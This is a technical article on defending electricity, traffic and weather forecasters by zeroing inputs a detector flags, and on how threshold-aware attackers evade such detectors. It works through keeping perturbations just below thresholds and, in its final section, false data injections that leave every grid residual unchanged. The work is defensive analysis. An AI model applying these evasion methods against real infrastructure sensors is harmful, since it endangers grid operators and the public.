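# Zeroing Flagged Inputs to Defend Forecasting Models, and Why Attackers Who Know the Detector Can Get Around It

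## How a forecasting system discards suspicious inputs

A forecasting model, or forecaster, uses a window of past readings to predict future ones. Grid operators use forecasters to schedule electricity supply, road authorities to anticipate congestion, and weather services to predict tomorrow's temperature and wind. Each reading in the window is one input, such as one meter's value for one hour. Sensors break, and an attacker with access to some of them can make them report false values. An operator can therefore place a detector ahead of the forecaster. The detector gives each input a suspicion score, and if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system flags the input and withholds its value from the forecaster.

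The simplest way to discard suspicious inputs is zeroing, which sets flagged inputs to zero and passes on the rest unchanged. It doesn't require retraining the forecaster or estimating the true reading. Its weak point is the detection threshold, because an attacker who knows it can put the whole false signal into inputs that stay below it. Researchers have rarely tested zeroing by itself. Most published defences replace the flagged reading with an estimate, repair the whole window, or only raise an alarm, so their results may not apply to zeroing.

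### One false reading

Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, simulated a distribution network with 109 commercial and residential loads. Every hour, a neural network predicted the total load for the next hour from the past 24 hours of meter readings (about 2,600 numbers) and temperatures.

Suppose a town has four meters, A to D, which read 10, 12, 8 and 10 megawatts, and its forecaster predicts 5% more than their sum for the next hour, or 42 megawatts. If an attacker makes meter B report 18 instead of 12, the forecast rises to 48.3 megawatts, and the operator buys 6.3 megawatts that nobody will use.

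Now suppose the detector flags meter B. Write the inputs as a list x, and next to it a second list m, the mask, with a 1 for each accepted input and a 0 for each flagged one. The forecaster then receives

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r

where the multiplication runs input by input and r is a list of stand-in values. Wherever m is 1 the reading passes through untouched, and wherever m is 0 the stand-in takes its place. Zeroing is the case r = 0. In replacement, r holds an estimate of the true reading, such as the last accepted value or an average of the neighbouring sensors. Some systems also let m take values between 0 and 1, which down-weights a doubtful reading without deleting it.

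*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) uses the same formula to train an anomaly detector rather than to defend a forecaster. A second network searches for the time steps whose masking most disturbs the detector's score, and the detector learns to keep its score steady when those steps are masked. The formula allows masked values to be replaced with either zero or a sensor average. *ARTA* uses each sensor's average within the window so that masking does not create artificial jumps in the data.

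### What zero means

If the inputs are in raw megawatts, zeroing meter B changes the town's inputs to 10, 0, 8 and 10. The forecast drops to 29.4, which is 12.6 too low, twice the error caused by the attack.

Neural forecasters usually receive standardised data instead. For each sensor, or each type of measurement, the system subtracts the average over the training data and divides by the standard deviation, so that zero represents the average. If meter B has its own scale and averages 11 megawatts, zeroing it has the same effect as a reading of 11, and the forecast comes out at 40.95, about one megawatt too low. So zeroing either doubles the damage or removes most of it, depending on a preprocessing step unrelated to security. Even with standardised data, the replacement value may be far from the true reading at the evening peak, because the average covers all hours of the day.

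A raw zero can also be standardised with the rest of the data, which turns it into minus the average divided by the standard deviation. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) used this value to imitate sensor outages in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, with no attacker or detector involved. In PEMS04, a standard collection of readings from 307 road sensors, speeds average 63.44 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 8.25, so a raw zero is about 7.7 standard deviations below average. The slowest speed in the collection is 3 miles per hour, so a forecaster trained on it receives no such input during training. A raw zero is less extreme for vehicle counts, which average about 209 per five minutes with a standard deviation of 157. It is only 1.3 standard deviations below average, and genuine zeros do occur.

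A zero means something different when the data is scaled another way. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data*, a 2019 paper, scaled speeds to between 0 and 1 and then set a random share of them to zero, so every missing value sits at the bottom of the scale.

Traffic archives usually record a missing measurement as zero. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (Zuo, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a zero looks exactly like a true count on an empty road at night. In METR-LA, a widely used set of speed readings from 207 sensors, 8.11% of the values are missing. Benchmark scoring often excludes missing values. For example, *GAS-PFN* (2026), which introduces a traffic forecaster, omits from its error averages every moment when the recorded true value is exactly zero.

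A forecaster trained on many false zeros may have learned to treat a zero as a gap, in which case zeroing does roughly what the defender wants. It may instead treat zero speed as standing traffic and predict a jam. Zuo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving the forecaster the mask along with the data, and they filled each gap with a weighted mix of recent readings and readings from neighbouring sensors. Plain zeroing gives the forecaster only x′, so it has no direct way to tell a deleted reading from a genuine one with the same value.

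### How detectors score an input

A range check, the crudest detector, flags any value outside fixed bounds. *Quality control*, a guide from the Italian weather service MeteoAM, requires observations to lie within climatological or physically meaningful limits. For traffic data, *TrafficKAN-GCN* (2025) treated values more than three standard deviations from the average as outliers and replaced them with a rolling average, to clean the data rather than to stop an attacker. Range checks catch dead sensors and clumsy forgeries. They would miss the attack on the toy town, because if meter B averages 11 megawatts with a standard deviation of 3, a reading of 18 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

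Residual checks are stricter because they compare each reading with the value the detector expected at that moment. The difference is called the residual. If the detector expected 12 megawatts from meter B at this hour, with a typical error of 1, then a reading of 18 is six typical errors away and looks very suspicious. Weather services have used such checks for years. According to *Data usage and quality control*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compares each measurement with a short earlier forecast and rejects it if the difference is more than five or six standard deviations from the typical difference. *Generic QC Filters*, from JCSDA, an American centre for satellite data, describes software that can either reject a flagged observation or down-weight it by doubling the error the system assumes for it.

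Weather forecasting systems can drop a rejected observation without putting a zero in its place, because the step that blends observations into the model's starting state works with any number of them. A neural forecaster with a fixed-size window needs a number in every slot, so a rejected input has to be replaced with a stand-in value, which creates problems that dropping the input would avoid.

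Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, formalize the residual check. The detector computes a score z and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold δ. In the standard chi-square detector, z is the squared residual divided by the variance of the forecasting error. The false alarm rate is the probability that z exceeds δ when there is no attack. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one lets the attacker alter readings more without being detected. Their detector takes its expected value from the forecaster's own earlier predictions, which is simple, but those predictions may rest on readings the attacker has already altered. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes taking the expected values and their variances from TimesFM, a large forecaster that Google trained on billions of data points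 from many fields. The operator then needs no model of the plant or network being protected.

Principal component analysis supplies the expected value in another way, from the other sensors at the same moment. The method finds the few patterns along which the sensors usually vary together and rebuilds each set of readings from those patterns alone:

x̂ = μ + PPᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ holds the sensors' averages and the columns of P hold the patterns. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the input that the patterns cannot reproduce. Suppose four meters always rise and fall by equal amounts, so that a single pattern describes them. All four are at their averages when an attacker adds 6 megawatts to one reading. The closest fit to the pattern raises all four readings by 1.5 megawatts. The altered meter then has a residual of 4.5, and each unaltered meter has one of −1.5 because the false reading has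 shifted the reconstruction. If the threshold on the size of the residual is 2, the detector flags only the altered meter, but if it is 1, the detector flags all four.

An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network. Engineers train it to compress normal data and then reconstruct them, and it tends to do poorly on combinations of readings unlike any in the training data. It can capture curved relationships, whereas principal components capture only straight-line patterns. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2019) set each electricity meter's threshold to its largest reconstruction error on the training data. This detector raises no false alarms on the training data, but it may raise them on new clean data. Zhou, Canady and colleagues later built a defence on this detector that erased the flagged readings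 and had the autoencoder rebuild them, so it too replaces readings instead of zeroing them.

### Which input is false?

Zeroing requires a detector that identifies which inputs are suspicious. If the detector only establishes that something in the window is wrong, the system can't select which values to zero, and zeroing the whole window would remove all the data the forecast is based on.

Many detectors give only a yes or no for the whole sample. Zhou, Li and colleagues noted that most applications need nothing more, but they chose thresholds for individual meters because they wanted a list of suspect meters. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an electricity defence that judges whole windows. Six small networks each examine a different kind of evidence, such as timing or the consistency of the forecasts, and a coordinating network accepts or rejects the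 window. A rejected window goes to a repair step, which finds a similar clean stretch from the same customer's history and uses it to set how strongly to smooth the suspect signal. Shi and colleagues repair rejected windows because only discarding suspicious inputs can leave the operator without a forecast.

The location of a suspicious input also has two coordinates, the time step and the sensor, and a detector may supply one without the other. The detector in *ARTA* scores each time step, then combines those scores into one for the segment by taking their average or maximum. Before they are combined, the scores identify a time step but not a sensor. The TimesFM proposal can identify the channel, because TimesFM forecasts each channel separately and a large residual therefore belongs to a particular one. However, its detector doesn't use what neighbouring channels could reveal. For road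 traffic, Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, computes a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for every sensor. Zeroing could use those scores directly, although Zhang gives them to the forecaster as extra information and deletes nothing.

### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker who knows nothing about the system can still send false numbers, but has to guess which ones will matter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate the gradient, which is how strongly and in which direction a small change to each input moves the forecast. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but can send queries to the forecaster and observe the resulting forecasts, or train an imitation on public data and hope that an attack on the imitation also works on the original. Zhang considers black-box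 attacks the realistic case for road traffic, because operators keep their models private, and treats white-box results as an upper bound.

The detector-aware attacker also knows the detector and its threshold. Anand and Pappas assume an attacker who has the forecaster, the scoring rule, the threshold, the false alarm rate and the historical data. They accept that a real attacker may know less, but assume the worst so that the defence does not depend on secrecy. Shi and colleagues assume a partly informed attacker, who can query the forecaster and understands the logic of the defence but does not know its calibrated settings. These distinctions matter because an attacker who knows the threshold can use it to work out how much change will pass, even if the same threshold would stop an uninformed attacker.

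The attacker's control over the inputs is limited too. In the simulations by Zhou, Canady and colleagues, the attacker could alter between 10% and 50% of the meters and shift each reading by at most 20%. Under that cap, the attacker in the toy example could raise meter B only from 12 to 14.4 megawatts, and the forecast would be 2.5 megawatts too high instead of 6.3. Zhang considers it implausible that an attacker could rewrite a fifth of a city's sensors, so Zhang's attacker controls only a few but can set those to any value the hardware could physically report.

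A real attacker also cannot change a reading once it is on record. A noon reading appears in the one o'clock window, the two o'clock window and many after that, so its false value must be the same in all of them. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) observed in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that existing attacks optimised each window separately and so assigned several contradictory values to the same reading. Much earlier work overlooked this constraint and therefore overstated what an attacker can do.

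### Current forecasters without a defence

Modern forecasters would not need this defence if false inputs had little effect on their predictions. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far. Time-series foundation models are large forecasters that learn from data across many fields and then predict new series without further training. The study attacked six of them on eight datasets, including electricity, weather, road traffic and sales, and tested no defence. It used a white-box attack on four models, following the gradient for 300 steps, and a black-box attack on all six, trying changes one at a time and keeping those that increased the error.

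The table shows the rise in forecast error as a multiple of the model's error on clean data, from the least to the most affected dataset. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Forecaster | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
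| TabPFN-TS | not reported | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not reported | 0.05 to 1.11 |

The most extreme results were all for TimesFM. The black-box attack barely affected UniTS, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. TimeMoE appears much more robust to the white-box attack than to the black-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows more. This is probably because the model switches between sub-networks internally, which disrupts the gradient that the white-box attack uses. If so, the attack's low scores are weak evidence that TimeMoE is robust.

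Not all the perturbations were tiny. The figures average over sixteen attack strengths, and if the series is standardised, the strongest let the attacker move every reading in the window by up to one standard deviation. An analyst looking at a chart might notice a change of that size, but a range check set at three standard deviations would mostly miss it.

Later work supports this. Su and colleagues used white-box and black-box attacks to degrade four leading forecasters on three datasets, even while keeping each false value the same across overlapping windows. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attack on live forecasts that acts only when the forecaster is confident and concentrates on the time steps with the most effect. This selectivity also made the attack harder to detect than the method it was compared with.

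Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the forecast responded to each time step in the input window, and repeatedly found that the most recent readings had the most effect. An attacker therefore has the most reason to alter those readings, but they are also the ones the forecast needs most. When a detector correctly flags them, the forecaster has to predict the next hour without data from the latest hours.

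## How far an attacker can move a forecast without being flagged

An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep every change below them, and several small changes can still add up to a large error. The attacker's task is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise |f(x + a) − y|

subject to sᵢ(x + a) ≤ tᵢ for every input i, and aᵢ = 0 for every input outside the attacker's control

Here x holds the true readings, a is the perturbation, f is the forecaster and y is the value it should predict. Each input i has a suspicion score sᵢ and a threshold tᵢ. A real attacker doesn't know y in advance, so they would try to move the forecast as far as possible from what it would be without the attack.

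Early studies did not model the detector. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits the number of altered readings, the average change or the largest change as a stand-in for the operator's checks. Anand and Pappas include the detector in the constraint, allowing the attacker any change that does not push the alarm rate above its normal level. They consider this more realistic because the risk of detection, rather than an arbitrary limit on size, restrains attackers in practice.

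### The limit for a linear forecaster

A linear forecaster multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose the detector scores each input by the size of its own residual, so that an unflagged reading lies within tᵢ of its expected value. If the true reading is exactly as expected, the attacker can move it by tᵢ in either direction, which moves the forecast by |wᵢ|tᵢ. By raising inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones, the attacker makes all the effects add up. The largest unflagged shift is

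S = Σ |wᵢ|tᵢ

where the sum runs over the inputs the attacker controls. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the version in which every input has the same limit: the worst-case error is the existing error plus that limit times the sum of the absolute weights. Measuring each input in units of its own threshold turns the unequal case into theirs. The attack therefore comes on top of whatever error the forecast already had.

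In this example, a forecaster has five inputs, each scaled so that zero is both its average and the value the detector predicts for it. The operator sets each input's threshold at two standard deviations of that input's normal residual.

| Input | Weight | Standard deviation of residual | Threshold | Largest unflagged shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
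| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector adds 10 to inputs 1 and 2, which have the largest weights. Without a defence, the forecast shifts by 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0. With zeroing, the system sets both readings to 0 because they are far above their thresholds, which removes the shift. This also removes what the true readings would have contributed to the forecast. If both true readings were 1, that contribution would have been 0.7, so zeroing reduces the error from 7.0 to 0.7.

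An attacker who knows the thresholds and controls two inputs picks inputs 3 and 1 instead, setting input 3 to 6 and input 1 to 2. Neither exceeds its threshold, so the detector flags nothing and the forecast shifts by 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. An attacker who controls all five inputs can shift it by 3.2. Zeroing limits how far an attacker can move the forecast, but one who knows the thresholds can reach that limit.

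The cap limits how far the forecast can move from the one the expected readings would give, but it can move further from the forecast the true readings would give. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, describe an attacker who reads the sensors, cancels each natural residual and then adds a false one at the threshold. If input 3 truly reads −6 and the attacker reports +6, the forecast moves by 1.8 instead of 0.9. In the worst case, the total distance from the forecast based on true readings is twice the cap.

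An attacker can also exceed the cap by triggering the deletion on purpose, unless zero lies within the threshold of the expected value. In the town with four meters, suppose the detector expects 12 megawatts from meter B and has a threshold of 2. An unflagged change can move the forecast by at most 2.1 megawatts. An absurd reading gets meter B zeroed, which lowers the forecast by 12.6 megawatts if the inputs are in raw megawatts.

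### Noisy sensors attract the attack

Operators usually have to give noisy sensors loose thresholds, or the detector would flag them constantly. This makes noisy sensors useful to an attacker even when the forecaster gives them little weight. Input 3 has less than half the weight of input 1 but three times the threshold, so it allows a larger shift. Inputs 3, 4 and 5 together carry 30% of the weight and account for 1.8 of the total shift of 3.2. If they had the same threshold as the other two inputs, the total would be 2.0.

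On clean data, the same noise does much less harm because independent errors partly cancel. In the example, ordinary residuals give the forecast a standard deviation of about 0.75. The attacker makes all the errors push the forecast in the same direction, which moves it by 3.2, more than four times that standard deviation.

The difference between how far ordinary noise and an attacker can move a forecast grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a forecaster averages 100 sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2. Ordinary noise moves the average by about 0.1, but an attacker who controls every sensor can move it by 2.0. An attacker who controls only two of the sensors can move it by just 0.04. Adding sensors protects against someone who can reach only a few of them, but not against someone who has broken into the network that carries all the readings.

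### The price of lower thresholds

Halving the thresholds halves the cap, but the detector then flags many more clean readings. The table is based on the assumption that residuals follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that the five inputs vary independently.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shift with two inputs | Shift with all five | Clean readings flagged | Clean windows that lose at least one reading |
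|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.55 | 4.8 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 3.2 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 32% | 85% |

Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation halves the damage from an attack, but the system then deletes about a third of its clean data, whether or not an attack occurs. That figure assumes Gaussian residuals, and real residuals may not be Gaussian. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) points out that an operator has to know the distribution of the scores to set a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, an operator who sets the threshold at two standard deviations can guarantee only that no more than 25% of clean readings lie beyond it.

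Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, found the same linear relation when estimating a plant's current state from sensors that are all under the attacker's control. Their detector raises alarms but doesn't delete any readings. In one example, the estimation error normally stays below 1.22. With the threshold just high enough to rule out false alarms, the bound on the error under an undetected attack was 19.37. Their figures imply that even a threshold close to zero would leave a bound of about 5.0, because an attacker who reports exactly what the system expects still hides the plant's actual state.

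They also simulated 1,000 random systems and found that the operator could often cut the threshold by a quarter with little increase in false alarms. A threshold that rules out every false alarm has to allow for the worst possible noise, which hardly ever occurs. Lowering such a threshold therefore adds some security with few extra false alarms, but a threshold of two standard deviations doesn't have this margin.

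The defender can also set different thresholds for different sensors. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, lower the thresholds where an undetected attacker could do the most damage and raise them where the attacker could do the least. In a simulated chemical plant, this substantially reduced the damage without increasing the total number of false alarms, although here too the detector only raised alarms. In the five-input example, setting the thresholds for inputs 1 and 3 at 1.8 standard deviations and the others at 2.2 leaves the expected number of flags on clean inputs unchanged and reduces the best attack with two inputs from 1.7 to 1.53. The best attack with all five barely changes, from 3.2 to 3.18, so the gain depends on the attacker having to choose which inputs to change.

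The defender can also change the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear model penalises large weights, much like Lasso, a standard method for keeping models simple. Smaller weights directly lower the sum in the formula. But if the perturbation assumed in training is large enough, the best solution sets every weight to zero, and the forecast no longer depends on the inputs.

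False alarms can help reveal an attack, because an attacker who always keeps a sensor below its threshold also stops its usual false alarms. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a clean sensor with independent Gaussian residuals would go 100 readings without a flag only about 1% of the time. Hashemi and colleagues note that an operator might notice the missing alarms, and they describe a more careful attacker who triggers alarms at the normal rate. If the detector only raises alarms, that attacker gains a lot, because the system still uses the flagged readings, which can be as extreme as the attacker likes. Zeroing removes this advantage because the extreme readings never reach the forecaster.

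### How a hard mask can hide the damage

Researchers often test a defence with a gradient attack, which takes repeated small steps in the most damaging direction. A mask that is either 0 or 1 disrupts it. While input 1 is below its threshold, raising it by 1 raises the forecast by 0.40. Above the threshold, the forecaster receives zero whatever the reading, so the gradient for that input is zero.

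Suppose the attack raises input 1 by 0.8 at each step. After two steps the reading is 1.6 and the forecast has moved by 0.64. The third step raises the reading to 2.4, so the detector flags it and the shift disappears. The gradient is now zero, so it can't direct the attack back to a smaller reading. A researcher who recorded only the final result would conclude that zeroing had stopped the attack completely, although a reading of 2 would have moved the forecast by 0.80.

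Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this mistake was in research on image classifiers. Of the nine defences they examined, all accepted by a leading conference that year, seven relied on unusable gradients. Their new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. One of their methods runs the real filter to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if the filter had passed every input through unchanged.

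That method is not enough against zeroing. It would restore the slope of 0.40 for input 1, but following that slope pushes the input further above the threshold. The method relies on the filter's output being close to its input, which is false for a reading the filter has replaced with zero. A fair test has to build the thresholds into the attack, for example by cutting every step back to the largest change that would not be flagged. On the five-input example, an attack with this correction reaches the full 3.2.

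According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of a failing attack is that damage doesn't increase when the attacker is allowed larger changes. Against zeroing, however, damage should rise only until every controlled input reaches its threshold, then stay level. If damage falls as the allowed changes grow, the attack is getting readings flagged and zeroed when it could have kept them below the threshold.

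Another sign, which the TimeMoE results also showed, is a black-box attack doing more damage than a white-box one. Anand and Pappas report this too, although their forecaster was smooth and nothing was masking its inputs. On a series of daily births in the United States, the forecaster's MAE was 379.1 on clean data and 379.5 under an undetected gradient attack. An attack that used no gradients, and only rescaled the input window to stay within the alarm threshold, raised it to 922.4. Testing only the gradient attack would have made the forecaster look almost immune. That attack probably did so little because its step size was small, a condition under which Anand and Pappas describe it as weak.

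A defence that passes these checks may still be breakable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the usual list of five signs of gradient obfuscation misses some cases. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against attackers who know the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten detectors by tailoring the attack to each one.

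All these results concern classifiers, mostly of images, so they don't give a failure rate for forecasting defences. They also don't show that every filter fails. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One failed under specially designed attacks, while another that produces more realistic images kept most of its accuracy. A defence that scores well against an ordinary gradient attack may or may not withstand a specially designed one.

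### Forecasters that are not linear

In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so the formula has no fixed weights to use. For small changes, the forecast's slope with respect to each input at the current readings can replace them. But a threshold of two standard deviations may allow changes too large for this approximation, because a network that responds weakly to a sensor near its usual value may respond strongly further away.

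A guaranteed cap has to use Lᵢ, the steepest slope for input i anywhere in the range the detector accepts. The shift is then at most Σ Lᵢtᵢ. For a large network these slopes are hard to calculate, and the resulting cap is often much higher than any shift an attack can achieve. The true worst case lies between the largest shift produced by a known unflagged attack and this cap.

For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues use a linear approximation around the current readings. They find the best attack on the approximation, take a small step, check it against the real detectors and repeat. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard when the attacker can alter only a limited number of sensors, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Choosing which sensors to alter is easy in the five-input example, where the attacker only has to sort the last column of the table. It becomes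 hard when each score depends on several readings, because changing one sensor can then make another look suspicious.

Anand and Pappas tested attacks on a neural forecaster that predicts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours. Even though they had fine-tuned the forecaster with adversarial training, an undetected attack raised its MAE from about 46 to 225 when the detector was an autoencoder, and to 108 when the detector measured the forecast error. The autoencoder also raised more false alarms, at four or five a month compared with two or three a year for the other detector.

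Anand and Pappas nevertheless rate the autoencoder as the stronger defence, because the attacker needed a larger perturbation for each unit of error. That comparison matters little to an operator, who is affected by the total error. The error-based detector's threshold of 400 on the combined error over the forecast explains the lower figure. Over 12 hours, it allows an average error of at most about 115. Neither detector deleted anything, so the results show how much error an attacker can cause without being flagged, not how zeroing would have affected the forecasts.

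### Attacks through a few other series

The linear formula suggests that controlling a few well-chosen inputs can be enough. Liu, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting*, tested this on neural forecasters that predict ten related series together. Their attacker tries to distort the forecast of one series, such as one customer's electricity use, but can alter only the histories of a limited number of the other series.

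The attack first finds the most damaging change to all the series, then keeps only the changes to the few series it altered most. A second version learns a probability of altering each series and uses those probabilities to select series at random, which makes the pattern harder to anticipate.

Liu and colleagues measured the damage by quantile loss, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values. On the electricity data, the non-random attack raised the loss by 20% when it altered one of the nine other series and doubled it when it altered five. The random version raised the loss by 50% with one series and more than tripled it with five. Results varied widely between test cases, so the 20% figure is uncertain, but the loss clearly increased with more altered series. On road traffic data, the non-random attack had no useful effect with one or three altered series and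 raised the loss by 21% with five.

The experiment shows that a forecast can depend heavily on a few other series, but not that an attack through those series would go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues capped each change "to avoid outlier detection", but the cap was half of the largest past value and they ran no detector. In a series that peaks at 100 megawatts, the attacker could move any reading by up to 50 megawatts. A residual check like those weather services use would probably catch many changes of that size.

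An attacker who alters fewer inputs also has to change each one more to produce the same shift. In the five-input example, an attacker who alters all five can shift the forecast by 1.7 by moving each reading just over halfway to its threshold. An attacker who alters only two has to move both all the way to their thresholds. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found a similar effect in energy forecasting, with a detector that compares forecasts from different subsamples of the window. An attack that altered 40% of the time steps had to make larger changes at each one to do comparable damage. The detector missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% of those that altered every step. Both figures are low, and the attack was not fitted to the detector's threshold.

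### Averaging over noise instead of flagging

Liu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, a defence that needs neither a detector nor a threshold. The system makes many copies of the input window, adds different random noise to each, runs the forecaster on every copy and averages the results:

g(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

An attack often relies on the forecaster responding sharply to a very specific combination of readings, and the added noise is meant to blur that response. The system also deletes nothing, so it can't delete a genuine extreme by mistake. But smoothing doesn't protect a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out to zero and leaves the forecast unchanged. The attacker in the five-input example still gets the full shift.

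Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that, for any level r, a perturbation can change the probability that the smoothed forecast falls below r by at most (√d/σ)·‖a‖, where d is the number of series and ‖a‖ is the overall size of the perturbation. Since a probability can never change by more than 1, this bound is informative only for small perturbations. With ten series, the perturbation must be smaller than about a third of σ. The guarantee does not directly cover the forecasters tested in the experiments, because the theorem assumes the same amount of noise everywhere and the experiments used noise proportional to each reading.

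In practice, the benefit of smoothing depended on the data and on how many series the attacker altered. With one electricity series altered, smoothing reduced the loss under the non-random attack from 0.341 to 0.283. With all nine altered, it made almost no difference (0.833 against 0.828). Under the random attack on one series, it raised the loss from 0.436 to 0.594. It worked far better on Wikipedia page views, where it cut the loss under the random attack on nine series from 0.846 to 0.275.

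Part of the improvement came from training the smoothed forecaster on noisy data. Liu and colleagues found that this training alone, without averaging, reduced the loss for one altered electricity series to 0.295. Averaging reduced it by only another 0.012. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, describe smoothing for numerical predictions as under-explored and use the model's gradient to obtain tighter guarantees. They demonstrated this on rotated images of handwritten digits, not on forecasts.

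## Detectors that check inputs against one another

The cap on an unflagged attack's effect, the sum of each input's weight times its threshold, holds only if the attacker can't change the values the detector expects. Many detectors calculate those values from other readings, some of which the attacker may control. The clearest results come from power-grid state estimation, which estimates a grid's present condition rather than forecasting it. Control centres collect more measurements than they need, find the grid condition that best fits them, and look for measurements that fit it badly.

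Grid operators have long deleted measurements that disagree with the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes a procedure in which software removes the measurement with the largest residual relative to its normal spread, estimates the grid's condition again, and repeats this until the remaining measurements agree. The software chooses what to delete in much the same way as a zeroing defense chooses what to zero, but it doesn't replace the deleted measurements with anything.

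### An attack that leaves every residual unchanged

The standard simplified model of a grid is linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z holds the m measurements, x the n unknown quantities that describe the grid (mostly voltage angles), and e the measurement noise. The matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre estimates x by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

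where W gives precise meters more weight. It raises an alarm if the combined size of the residuals, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some error c, and adds a = Hc to the measurements. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residuals are

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves every residual unchanged, so a detector that uses only residuals gives the same result as it would on clean data, whatever its threshold.

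In this example, three equally precise meters measure two unknowns, the loads of two districts. Meter 1 measures the first district, meter 2 the second, and meter 3 their total. The alarm threshold is 1.

| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated loads | Combined residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 12 | 22.6 | 10.2 and 12.2 | 0.35 |
| 3 added to meter 1 | 13 | 12 | 22.6 | 12.2 and 11.2 | 1.39 |
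| 3 added to meters 1 and 3 | 13 | 12 | 25.6 | 13.2 and 12.2 | 0.35 |

An attacker who changes only meter 1 triggers the alarm, because the district readings no longer add up to the total. An attacker who also changes meter 3 moves the first estimate by the full 3 megawatts without changing the residuals. The same method could add 300 megawatts, so only a different kind of check, such as a range check, would limit the damage.

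Detectors based on principal components have the same weakness, since they also rebuild the readings from a few linear patterns. Any perturbation that is a combination of those patterns leaves the residuals unchanged. If four meters normally rise and fall together, an attacker can add 5 megawatts to each without changing any residual. If a model forecasts 5% more than the sum of the four readings, its forecast would then be 21 megawatts too high.

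The proof assumes a linear model, but real grids are nonlinear. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that a similar failure can occur in the full nonlinear model of an alternating-current grid. Residual checks may be unable to distinguish false measurements from normal data if the false measurements remain consistent with the physics and with one another.

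### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs H, so in practice they must know the current layout of the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of their paper under the same title, point out that the layout changes often because of maintenance and outages, and that normally only the control centre has it. However, keeping the layout secret may not be enough. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) considers attackers who try to learn the necessary parameters from the measurements.

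The attacker also has to control every meter that Hc changes. If the attacker controls k meters, the other m − k must show no change, which gives m − k equations for the n unknowns in c. When k is at least m − n + 1, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a hidden attack exists whichever meters the attacker controls. In the three-meter example, controlling any two meters is enough.

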